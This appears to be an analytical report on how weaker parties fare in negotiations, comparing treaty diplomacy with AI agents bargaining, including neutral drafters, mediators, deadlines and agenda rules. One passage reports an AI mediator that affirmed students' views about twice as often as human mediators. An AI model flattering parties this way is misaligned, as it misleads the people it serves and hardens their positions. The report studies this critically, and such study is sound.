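In the earlier example, two sellers agreed to sell jointly at 70, for a gain of 15 each. The buyer can privately offer one of them 56. That seller would gain 16, the buyer would save 14, and the other seller would get nothing. If the other seller expects this, it will try to offer the buyer a lower price first, and the group will break up, much as observers expected the G22 to.

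Software could hold a deposit from each member in escrow and pay it to the others if that member sells separately. The deposit has to exceed the extra gain the buyer could offer a member for leaving. The buyer would pay a deserter almost 70, which is a gain of almost 30 instead of 15, so a deposit of 15 is enough. If ten sellers shared the same gain of 30, each would get only 3 by staying, while a deserter could still get almost 30, so the deposit would have to be 27, nine times what each seller gains from membership. Larger groups are therefore harder to hold together this way, and sellers who are short of cash may be unable to join. The software would also have to detect the separate sale, which it could not do if the buyer and the deserter dealt outside the platform.

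Groups that bind their members can also join larger agreements. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models these nested agreements, using linked carbon markets as the main example. In the model, everyone covered by a new agreement must sign it, a single member may be able to end it, and when a smaller agreement ends, every larger one that contains it ends too. Heitzig proves that once one agreement covers everybody, nobody dissolves it.

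Reaching that point is harder. Three parties always get there, and so do larger groups that care little about the future. Larger groups of patient parties may not, if some members prefer a smaller arrangement. A large seller of emission permits, for example, may do better in a market that shuts out a competitor. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators make this problem more relevant, because when a round takes seconds, parties lose almost nothing by holding out for a better division. The model assumes that parties can pay each other any amount, so it may be too optimistic about groups whose members have little money.

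### Is a group of sellers a cartel?

A competition authority treats two rival sellers who agree to charge 70 as a cartel. American and European law both forbid competitors to agree on prices, even when software makes the agreement. States don't have this problem, because no competition law applies to a caucus at a treaty conference.

The law has a good economic basis. When the two sellers join forces, the buyer's gain falls from 60 to 30, and the merger creates no new value. If the group sets one price of 70 for everyone, a buyer who values the good at 60 goes without it, although a sale at 50 would have benefited both sides. In *Unity suggests strength*, the players who merged made the third player worse off without gaining significantly themselves. Vohra and Ray discuss both cartels and groups that provide public goods as applications of their theory, and the same calculation applies to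 both. A joint price that is fair against a retailer with thousands of suppliers would be abusive against a single shopper, so whether a group protects the weak depends on who is on the other side.

Lawmakers have made exceptions on roughly these grounds. The United States exempts trade unions and lets farmers sell through cooperatives. Since 2021, Australia has let businesses with a yearly turnover below A$10 million bargain as a group with their suppliers and customers. A platform for AI agents could use a similar limit to decide who may form a group, if local law allows such groups.

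Some remedies for weak agents come closer to a cartel than others. Many principals can use the same strong model without agreeing on anything, as long as it doesn't pass information between them. A shared record of prices is riskier. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential data and avoid competing. A single negotiator for rival sellers is the riskiest, because it has access to all their costs and sets all their prices. But it is also the only one of these remedies that would have helped the two sellers whose price fell to 40.

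## Does it help if a neutral party drafts the text?

A weak party that has no one to form a group with, or that competition law bars from forming one, can still get help from a neutral drafter. The drafter writes the agreement, and the parties only have to say what is wrong with it and whether they accept it. Neutral drafters seem to be good at finding terms that benefit everyone. But they have a lot of freedom in how they divide the gains, so the weaker party may or may not get a larger share.

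### One draft that belongs to nobody

Diplomats call the method the single negotiating text. Simmons (2022) credits it to Roger Fisher, co-author of the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. The drafter first talks to each party separately about what it needs and why, then writes one complete draft and shows it to everyone, making clear that it is nobody's offer. Each party criticises the draft without having to accept any part of it. The drafter keeps revising it and collecting criticism until further changes don't improve it, then asks each party to accept or reject the whole text.

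A weak negotiator is less exposed under this procedure. In ordinary haggling, an agent that gives way on the delivery date has usually lost that point even if it gets nothing in return. Here it commits its principal only once, at the end, when it can compare the whole text with its principal's fallback. It also doesn't have to invent a package that the other side might accept. But it must tell the drafter what matters to its principal, so it depends on the drafter to keep that confidential.

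### The Law of the Sea

The method was tried on the largest scale at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, where more than 150 countries negotiated rules for the oceans. According to Lake, in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, delegations meeting in Geneva in 1975 had been deadlocked for six weeks when they asked the chairs of the three main committees to write a single text. In a note at the front of the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), the conference's president called the text a "procedural device" that committed no one, and every delegation could still propose amendments.

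Stevenson and Oxman (1975), who were members of the US delegation, describe the session in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*. The Second Committee, which had the most issues to settle, began with a paper listing alternatives on virtually every issue, and its chair produced one text eight weeks later. A delegation of two can mark up a single text but might never get through all the alternatives and work out who supports each. That must have saved small delegations a good deal of work, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

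Small states still needed delegates in the private groups that produced much of the Second Committee's text. One of these groups, made up of legal experts from some 40 countries, met daily. A state with no one in such a group could object only after others had chosen the wording. But a small state with a capable diplomat could help write the text. Fiji, for example, chaired the group on straits with the United Kingdom.

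The text from the First Committee, which dealt with mining the deep seabed, favoured the weaker side. The chair of its working group wrote a first draft that largely reflected developing countries' positions, then consulted widely and revised it. The revision missed the deadline, so the official text did not include it. The official text reserved six of the 36 seats on the mining authority's council for countries with a large stake in seabed minerals, while the revised draft reserved nine for industrialised countries with investments or technology in that field. Stevenson and Oxman had an interest in calling the text one-sided, because their government wanted guaranteed access for its companies, but the difference between the two drafts supports their claim.

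The advantage didn't last. The United States voted against the finished treaty in 1982, mainly because of its seabed rules, and in 1994 other countries agreed to change those rules to meet the objections of industrial states. A drafter can write a text that favours weak parties, but strong parties with a good fallback can still refuse to sign it.

### Camp David

President Jimmy Carter used the same method in September 1978 to negotiate peace between Egypt and Israel. According to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, the Egyptian and Israeli leaders were no longer speaking to each other after a few days, so Carter took proposals to one and then the other. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit lists multiple annotated drafts of the two agreements. Carter did some of the drafting himself. A draft on the Sinai peninsula in Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp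 David Negotiations* shows that he changed the earliest date for Israel's first withdrawal from six months after the peace treaty to three months.

The peace between Egypt and Israel has lasted, but Quandt (2016), who worked on the talks for Carter, judges that the summit succeeded only in settling the dispute between them. Its plan for Palestinian self-rule in the West Bank and Gaza was never carried out. The Palestinians had no delegation at Camp David, so they could neither criticise the drafts nor vote on them. A single text does not prevent harmful exclusion if the drafter consults only the parties at the talks.

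Carter was also far from disinterested. The United States could reward both countries with aid, which makes it hard to say how much the procedure contributed to the peace. Strieff's thesis, *President and Peacemaker*, is about how American domestic politics affected Carter's diplomacy.

### The drafter's own power

In the earlier sale example, the seller's limit price is 40 and the buyer's is 100. A drafter who knows both limits and asks for a yes or no can get agreement at 70, but also at 45 or 95, since both sides prefer either price to no deal. The final vote lets each side reject a deal that is worse for it than no deal, but the drafter decides how to split the gains, a power the proposer would otherwise have. A drafter who slightly favors the buyer could write 60, and the seller would have no way to prove the bias.

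Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why governments hand over this power anyway. Each government has reason to hide what it would accept, and if they all do, they can miss an agreement that would suit everyone. A chair who hears from each in confidence can find that agreement. But this private information and control of the procedure also let the chair steer the result. Tallberg expects chairs to use both for their own gain as well as the group's, and notes that states compete to appoint them.

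An experiment also suggests this. In *Where Power Resides in Committees*, Granic and Wagner (2019) gave the chair of a small committee only the right to break ties, and chairs still had more control over decisions than theory predicts.

Strong states can influence a drafter in several ways. Blavoukos and Bourantonis point out that chairs depend on political support as well as inside information, and a chair who needs support has good reason to keep the largest states satisfied. Critics of the plastics chair's guide for negotiators suspected something similar. The trade secretariat was hardly representative, since all its heads until 1999 came from western Europe.

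Strong states can also rewrite the draft later. In December 1991, Arthur Dunkel, then head of the GATT secretariat, issued a complete draft of the Uruguay Round agreements, settling many points that governments had left open. The United States and the European Community then renegotiated parts of the farming chapter between themselves, and the final agreements included their changes.

A drafter who seems partial can lose the parties' cooperation. At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to only a few governments leaked to the press, and developing countries accused the hosts of working for rich ones. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) finds that countries in the climate talks let a chair mediate only when they trust her competence and good faith. A small supplier lacks this power on a large buyer's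 platform, because the drafter will stay in place whether or not the supplier trusts it.

### AI drafters working for people

A language model has already written single texts for groups of people. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, which collects private opinions on a political question and drafts statements the whole group might endorse. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) explains that it ranks the drafts by predicting how much each member will like them. The members then criticise the best one, and the system revises it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) recounts that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and that groups moved closer to agreement. But participants had no money at stake and no fallback to protect, and the statements were not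 binding.

Yang and Nyarko tested an AI drafter whose text could bind people. They had 344 participants negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, and a second copy of the model used the interviews to write a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

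Both sides accepted the new terms in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. Participants who had the drafter rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on average on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 4.90 for the others. Some of that difference may come from the attention they got by being interviewed, since the others weren't. The experiment also didn't measure what each agreement was worth, so the only evidence for joint gains is that people accepted the new terms and liked them.

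The drafter left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added terms on matters such as payment dates, transfer fees and guarantees. Every proposal contained such terms, compared with 12 of the 75 agreements the same pairs had written themselves.

The sale at 50 shows why such a drafter cannot do much about an uneven split. The seller gains 10 and the buyer 50. If the drafter adds terms worth 6 to each, the gains rise to 16 and 56, and the buyer still gains 40 more than the seller. Moving the price to 70 would cost the buyer 20. Because the buyer can now fall back on the first deal, it would refuse that change unless the other new terms were worth at least 20 to it.

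A drafter who came in before the deal could propose 70, but people would tend to be less candid then than after the split was settled. A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it while the price is open and little reason to do so afterwards. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions in which the supplier knew which location the buyer preferred. Suppliers recommended that location 94% of the time after winning the contract, but only 42% of the time before the auction, when doing so could have forced them to lower their price.

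Older software for improving finished deals did much worse. On a research system called Inspire, 163 pairs reached agreements that left joint gains unused, and only 21 of them improved their deal. Those pairs had to reopen talks, and the software relied on preferences they had stated before negotiating. With a language model, each person only had to answer some questions and accept or reject a finished text. This simpler process probably matters most to people who find negotiating hard.

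An AI mediator can also help a party prepare. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates by talking for eight to ten minutes to either a system built on GPT-4o or a professional mediator. The system estimated what students wanted with 36% less error than the mediators did. This could help principals who lack clear priorities, as many of the small-state negotiators in Jones and Deere Birkbeck's survey did.

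But 36.6% of the system's messages affirmed what the student had said, about twice the human rate. Students who talked to it came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a person came to see them as less important. A drafter that flatters each side in private may make them less willing to compromise. In a second study, new instructions cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8%. The students did not negotiate afterward, so the effect on their deals is unknown.

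Hale and Gratch (2026) came closer to testing a mixed pair of negotiators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They had 164 people play a seller in a dispute with GPT-4o over a basketball jersey. Each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but these differences could be due to chance.

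When the two sides cared about different things, the human sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one. The buyers' gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment didn't establish which side was weaker, so these results don't show that AI mediation helps the weaker side. The mediators could also see both parties' preferences.

### A mediator between AI agents

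In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) put a mediator between two AI agents trading goods in 30 markets where one agent was better placed to take gains from the other. The mediator, a third copy of the same model, proposed one trade to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. The total came close to the maximum when the mediator knew exactly what the goods were worth to each agent. When the mediator knew less, the agents did better by negotiating directly.

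Giving that information to the agents themselves, by contrast, helped the better-placed agent and hurt the other. When two copies of GPT-6 Sol negotiated directly, learning the other side's exact values, instead of only which goods it preferred, raised the better-placed agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered the other agent's gain by 22.5%. A mediator can therefore make good use of information that a stronger party would exploit.

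However, the mediator's task was to maximise the total, and Erdogan and colleagues do not report how the mediated gains were split. They also gave the mediator the true values. In a real negotiation it would have to ask the parties for these, and a more capable agent may be better at misleading it. If the buyer's agent in the sale convinced a drafter that its limit was 80, and the drafter aimed for the halfway price, the draft would set the price at 60 instead of 70.

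Both agents were copies of one model, so this tested unequal positions. No experiment yet seems to have put a neutral drafter between a strong AI agent and a weak one and measured what each gained. Other work on AI mediators mostly measures whether people or agents agree. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 14,000 mediations of civil disputes and scored them on acceptance, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit. *ProMediate* (2025) tracks how consensus develops in simulated talks among several parties. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) had groups of three people divide real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power, but measured success by whether they reached a valid deal. A mediator could score well on all of these measures by persuading the weaker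 side to give in.

### Letting the agents only vote

Mark Klein and colleagues published an automated version of the single text in 2003, in which a mediator program proposes complete contracts and the agents only vote on them. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applies this protocol to networks that have to share Wi-Fi channels. The mediator takes the last contract that every agent accepted, changes one randomly chosen item, and calls a vote. If all agents accept, the new contract replaces the old one. When time runs out, the last accepted contract becomes the agreement.

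Voting takes less skill than drafting. If a contract has five clauses with four options each, a drafter has to search 1,024 possible versions for one that the others will also accept. A voter only compares the proposal with the current contract, which differs from it in one clause. The voters in Ali's games never made a mistake, while a proposer running on the same model seldom found a plan that benefited everyone. In Sarker and colleagues' games, however, small models without a reasoning step often voted for deals that left them worse off.

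The simplest voter, called a hill climber, accepts a change only if it leaves its principal at least as well off as before. If the first contract is no worse than the fallback and the agent values each change correctly, it can never end up with a deal worse than the fallback. But it can miss deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a price cut would save the buyer 10 and cost the seller 10, while later delivery would save the seller 15 and cost the buyer 5. Together the two changes leave each side 5 better off. A mediator that changes one clause at a time cannot reach this deal, because the seller rejects the price cut and the buyer rejects the later delivery.

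The usual remedy is an agent that accepts some losses early and becomes stricter as the deadline approaches. This works well if both agents do it. If only one does, it makes all the concessions, and Klein and colleagues found that flexible agents fared badly against hill climbers, which reject any draft that is worse for them than the current one. A principal with a weak agent would be safer with the hill climbers' rule, even if that meant giving up some joint gains.

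An agent's skill can still affect the price under this protocol. If the mediator proposes prices at random in our sale and both agents accept anything better than no deal, the first price they both accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 100. The average is 70, however well the agents haggle. But if the buyer's agent rejects everything above 55, the average falls to 47.50, and the seller gains 7.50 instead of 30. Holding out this way takes about four times as many proposals, so the buyer has to be patient. Once a price has been accepted, two hill climbers will never agree to change only the price, because any such change hurts one of them. Yang and Nyarko's pairs were in much the same position after their first deal.

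In later versions, the agents submit bids and the mediator looks for contracts that fit all of them. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) objects that these protocols need a trusted mediator, which may not exist. Agents can reduce the need for trust by disclosing less. For example, the mediator in *Reaching Unanimous Agreements Within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (2016) receives only limited information about what each team member wants. A mediator that sees only votes receives even less, although repeated votes on price can still reveal an agent's limit.

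### Keeping an AI drafter neutral

The drafter's loyalty is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since a platform could offer AI drafters cheaply. A retailer that runs thousands of negotiations a year is worth far more to a drafting service than any one supplier, even if the two sides split every fee equally. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can owe loyalty to its users while it also owes it to shareholders. Yang and Nyarko think this worry has less force when the intermediary serves two individuals in a single transaction and doesn't sell their information, but a retailer and its suppliers are not in that position.

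It would help if all users paid a flat levy and the platform picked each drafter at random from a list that buyers and suppliers had both approved. The agents could also help choose the drafter. In *CoopEval* (2026), which studies cooperation in strategy games, AI agents each design a mediator and then select one by an approval vote. But a weak agent might not notice that a design is biased, so its principal may do better to rely on a trade association's advice.

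The drafter's model also matters. If the buyer uses the same model, it can rehearse against copies of the drafter until it finds the arguments that move the price. The drafter may also find arguments from a copy of itself more convincing. The experiments don't show how serious these risks are, because Erdogan and colleagues used one model for all three roles, and Hale and Gratch used OpenAI models for both the buyer and the AI mediator. Until someone tests this, a drafter from a company that supplies neither side seems safer.

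Confidentiality is hard to guarantee because the draft itself can reveal secrets. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes sealed computing environments where two agents can inspect an invention and bargain over it without anyone outside reading what they disclose. The environment releases the invention and the payment only if the agents make a deal. A drafter working in one would still have to show the parties its draft. A seller with a limit of 40 who receives a draft at 70, and knows that the drafter aims for the halfway point, can work out that the buyer would have paid 100. That is harmless if the two never meet again, but a supplier who deals with the same retailer every year would reveal its limit before the next negotiation. A drafter could obscure the limits by moving the price slightly off the halfway point, but the split would then be slightly less even.

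A platform also can't rely on users to report a biased drafter. Yang and Nyarko's participants rated their agreements as fairer when they had the drafter (5.55 against 4.84 out of 7), although it almost never changed the price. A better check is for an auditor to test the drafter on invented cases with known limit prices. Neither swapping the parties' names nor hiding instructions in one side's documents should change the price it writes. The most important test for weaker parties is to have a strong model and then a weak one present the same facts for the seller. If the drafter writes 70 for the strong model and 62 for the weak one, having the weaker agent still costs the seller 8.

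## Which agenda and timing rules limit the stronger side?

Without a neutral drafter, the parties write their own offers, and the outcome depends heavily on who may make an offer, in what order and by when. In theory, a weaker party gains a lot if it can make its own proposal and no other party can set the deadline. Experiments with AI agents have mainly shown how much the first offer matters. Nobody seems to have tested agenda and timing rules between a strong agent and a weak one.

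### The only proposal on the table

In some American states, a school board proposes a budget and residents vote on it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback budget set by law. Residents can't put a smaller budget to the vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models such votes, with an official who wants to spend as much as possible making one take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

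In a simple example, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject, and spending is 0 if they reject it. The deciding voter wants a budget of 4, and the official wants 10. If this voter cares only about how far the budget is from 4, the official can propose 8 and get it, because 8 is as close to 4 as 0 is. If voters could amend the proposal, one of them would suggest 4, and a majority would prefer that to 8.

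The official gains most when the voter's fallback is worst. If spending without an agreement were 2, the official could get no more than 6, and if it were 3, no more than 5. Romer and Rosenthal therefore draw the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with no budget at all.

The voter in this example already has a veto and still ends up with 8. A right to make counterproposals would help more, but it wouldn't guarantee 4 in a two-party deal because the other side also has to agree. Both sides prefer anything between 4 and 8 to no deal, so they would bargain over that range.

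On paper, any state can add an item to the provisional agenda of climate treaty talks. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), a draft that the talks still use, requires the secretariat to include any item that a state proposes in time. States vote on proposals about the same question in the order they arrived, and they vote on amendments before the proposal itself. If a state withdraws its proposal, any other state can reintroduce it, so a large sponsor can't end consideration of a text by withdrawing it.

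These voting rules do little in practice. A guide from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, explains that states never agreed on what majority a vote would need, so they take all decisions by consensus. A small state's text can therefore be dropped without anyone having to vote against it. States can also delete or defer an item when they adopt the agenda.

A right to propose also doesn't oblige anyone to respond. At the Cancún trade conference in 2003, the G20 coalition of developing countries, also called the G22, had a full proposal on farming. Lamp recounts that Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, wrote down the group's demands and then asked its delegates to continue. They didn't understand, so he explained that they also had to say what they would offer in return. Nobody answered, and Zoellick left.

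Software could enforce the right more strictly by requiring a vote on each party's own proposal before the talks can end. In most of Ali's games, the compromise that would have helped all three groups never reached a vote, and this rule would have forced a vote on it. The rule would need a cap on proposals, since a strong agent could otherwise submit hundreds. An open agenda fills up even among states, and the submissions summarised in UNFCCC (2025) call for streamlining it.

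Long lists of options can hurt AI agents too. The Microsoft study *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents answer them. When a search for restaurants returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

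In the same market, agents have five possible actions, but only businesses can send a formal order proposal. A customer's agent can ask for a lower price in a text message, but it can pay only for an order that a business has proposed. This does limited harm when the customer can go to another restaurant. But if a supplier had one large customer and only that customer could make proposals, the supplier would be in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's voter.

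Rotation is another way to share this power. In the climate talks, the presidency normally rotates among five regional groups, and the president cannot represent a country at the same time. Two AI agents could take turns proposing, or the platform could toss a coin before each round to choose the proposer. Either rule would be less help to a weak agent that writes poor proposals, though a neutral drafter could write them for it.

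### The first number

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a model negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date and warranty. They randomly set how much each side cared about each term. In the 123 sedan trials, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

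The researchers didn't assign the opening prices at random, so something else may explain part of this link. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar pattern in *AgoraBench*, a set of simulated markets. Cameras generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. They sold for less when the buyer made the first offer.

The order of opening offers can have an extreme effect. In the simulated exchange in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents on the side that moved first opened with widely varying demands. Almost all agents on the other side then opened exactly at their own limit price, so they would make no profit if someone accepted.

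Having both sides submit their first offers simultaneously wouldn't protect an agent that reveals its limit unprompted, even though it stops each side from reacting to the other's opening offer. When the models in *LLM Rationalis?* exchanged only numbers, every buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed that same limit early when they were selling. If such a seller also opened at $225,000, the two offers would match immediately and the seller would gain nothing.

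A strong model might also resist an opening price that a weak one follows. Cosentino and colleagues ran their main experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. These agents made poor use of what they knew. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained and the seller lost slightly. The newer GPT-6 Sol agents in Erdogan and colleagues' markets did exploit such knowledge, so they may also be less swayed by an opening price. If so, letting the stronger side open would hurt the weaker side more than Cosentino and colleagues' trials suggest, because both sides in those trials ran the same model.

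### What waiting is worth

The party that can wait longer has an advantage, whoever makes the first offer. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one accepts. Let *d1* and *d2* be the discount factors, which measure patience, of the first and second parties to propose.

Each proposer offers the other side just as much as it could get by refusing and proposing next. If the first mover keeps *x* when it proposes and the second mover keeps *y* when it proposes, then 1 − *x* = *d2* × *y* and 1 − *y* = *d1* × *x*. Solving these two equations gives the first mover's share:

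*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*).

The table applies this to the earlier sale, with limits of 40 and 100.

| Who moves first | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | First mover's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 68.40 |
| Buyer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 57.10 |
| Seller | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 61.40 |

Letting the impatient seller move first raises the price by about 4, while making the seller as patient as the buyer would raise it by about 11.

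Faster rounds don't remove the more patient party's advantage. They reduce only the first mover's advantage, which *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes disappears when both parties are very patient. If each round took a tenth as long, the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 would become about 0.99 and 0.98, and the buyer would get about 68% of the surplus whichever side moved first.

This matches how people bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid less. The patience set in the prompts also had a large effect on the split between Liang and Xu's agents.

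Rubinstein also considered parties that pay a fixed cost for every round. The first mover gets the whole sum if its cost is even slightly lower than the other party's. That prediction is too extreme to take literally, but the case could matter for AI agents if a platform charges per message or a person has to approve each offer. A platform could remove this particular disadvantage by not charging for extra rounds.

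### Who sets the deadline

A deadline changes the result because the last offer before it is take-it-or-leave-it. Suppose the buyer moves first and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. With two rounds, the seller makes the last offer and could then take the whole surplus, so the buyer has to offer the seller 90% of it in the first round, and the price is 94. With three rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and keeps 91% of the surplus, and the price is 45.40. A party that can choose the number of rounds can therefore choose which side gets most of the surplus.

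For the same reason, an equal limit on rounds still favors one side. The protocol also has to specify who makes the last offer, and a coin toss would be fairer than a fixed order.

Another possible rule is to set no fixed last round and give the talks a small chance of ending after each refusal. Delay then becomes risky for both sides, so the difference in patience matters less. If a coin toss decided who moved first, a 10% chance of ending would reduce the patient buyer's average share from 68% to 61%. But some deals would be lost. Liang and Xu's agents took 2.98 rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25. At that pace, the rule would end almost a fifth of the negotiations before the agents agreed, unless the risk made them settle sooner.

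*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that language models adapt unreliably to a running clock, so a limit on the number of rounds is probably safer than a time limit.

Treaty conferences often run past their published closing dates, which favours large delegations. The climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 ended two days late. A week earlier, one plenary session had begun at about 11.20 pm and the next at 1 am (Kung, 2026, *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*). A delegation of two cannot work in shifts as a delegation of hundreds can. The rules of procedure require two thirds of the states to be present for a decision, so up to a third can be absent when it is made.

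### Time to read and compare

Notice periods should give small delegations time to study a text and consult their capitals. Under the climate rules, the secretariat must send out a proposed protocol at least six months before the session that could adopt it. Delegates should have copies of ordinary proposals by the day before the meeting. But the president can allow discussion of amendments that arrive on the same day, as late compromises often do.

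States have also tried to limit overlapping meetings. The WTO (2002) reported that members organising the Doha Round endorsed a guideline that only one negotiating body should meet at a time, for the sake of smaller delegations. Such guidelines are easy to ignore. According to the WTO's minutes, a delegate at the first meeting of a later group, on customs procedures, still asked for meetings "in sequence and not in parallel" and for three working days' notice. The delegate gave Tanzania as an example of a country with too few people to attend parallel meetings.

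The climate talks are just as hard to follow. In a toolkit, the development research institute IIED (2023) warns new delegates from the poorest countries that many meetings run in parallel and some are closed. Under UNFCCC texts, large delegations are now invited to limit their overflow badges, which admit additional delegates, to 500. The small states in Klöck and Castro's study sent 12 people on average, so this limit would hardly narrow the gap even if every large state respected it. There seems to be no study of whether small states got better terms when conferences followed such rules.

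AI agents can read a contract in seconds and attend any number of meetings at once, but they still need time to compare offers. In Bansal and colleagues' market, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Among the leading models, a business's position in the search results made little difference, so its advantage came from answering quickly.

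If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The experiment shows that agents stop looking, but not how much they lose by doing so. The danger is that businesses will compete on speed instead of price. That would penalise agents that reason before they answer, even though reasoning reduced the number of losing deals GPT-5.4-Mini accepted in Sarker and colleagues' games.

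A platform could collect the offers that arrive within a minute and pass them on together in random order. Order affects newer agents' choices too. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave models identical descriptions of software tools and found that the first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude preferred the second. It recommends a random order for tool directories. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards the first option among shopping agents, and *PriceBench* (2026) requires a booking agent to pass a test for such effects before trying to measure its preferences. A random order treats sellers equally on average, but it doesn't make the buyer's agent compare their offers.

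Agents seem able to learn to compare offers well. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller's agent that delays agreement and checks what other buyers would pay. It did better than GPT-5.1 set to high reasoning, even though it contacted fewer buyers (2.4 on average against 3.8). GPT-5.1 sold to the buyer with the largest budget only 46.5% of the time. That buyer made the highest opening offer in 63.7% of cases, so an agent that collected every opening offer and chose the highest would have chosen that buyer more often.

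A compulsory pause before acceptance might give weak agents the same opportunity, but only if they use it. In *PrefBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus sold goods to buyers who kept their maximum price secret. The models' instructions included the number of turns remaining and a warning against aiming only for immediate acceptance. Each model still settled in the first round in more than 98% of 7,500 negotiations, and earned far less than a simple rule for making concessions did.

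The pause would therefore be more useful if someone else used the time. A program could check the price against the principal's limit, the principal could review the deal, or another buyer could make an offer, which would improve the seller's fallback. The rule would have to keep the original offer open during the pause, or the stronger side could withdraw it to punish anyone who waits.

### Small rooms

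At the WTO, the hardest bargaining often takes place in "Green Room" meetings, which are named after a conference room and to which the director-general or a chair invites only some members. Small groups can settle wording that more than a hundred delegations could not, but the excluded countries don't see the text until it is nearly finished. According to Lamp, part of a trade negotiator's expertise is knowing how to keep countries that offer no concessions from participating meaningfully.

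After many developing countries complained about their exclusion at the 1999 Seattle conference, WTO members kept the small meetings but agreed on conditions for them. The Doha Round principles give all members a chance to debate their views in informal consultations and require frequent reports to the full membership. Receiving a report helps a country less than attending the meeting, since the report often arrives after the others have traded their concessions.

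The president of the Antalya conference invited all ministers to a single meeting "at one place and one time so that everyone hears the same thing", but negotiating the texts remained the job of smaller groups.

When more than two AI agents bargain, a private channel between some of them has the same effect as a Green Room. Banning private channels would also prevent weaker agents from forming a caucus. A protocol could instead require agents to post any privately drafted text to everyone, with a fixed time for comments and counterproposals before the vote. An excluded agent could then put its own version to the vote, although a majority could still settle the text in advance.

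### Package deals

The Doha Round also followed the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", in the WTO's words. This protects a party that makes concessions early, because it can take them back if the others offer nothing in return. It also allows trades across issues. Suppose one clause would leave the weaker party 10 points better off and the stronger 4 worse off, while another would leave the stronger 15 better off and the weaker 8 worse off. Each side would reject the clause that makes it worse off, but the package leaves the weaker party 2 points better off and the stronger 11.

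The split is uneven, and whoever assembles the package can make it more uneven. The stronger party could add a clause that leaves the weaker one another 1.50 worse off, and the weaker party would still sign. The climate rules let any state ask for a separate vote on part of a proposal. A separate vote would remove the added clause, but if either side could also demand one on the original two clauses, the trade would fail. An AI protocol might therefore allow separate votes only on clauses that a party adds late.

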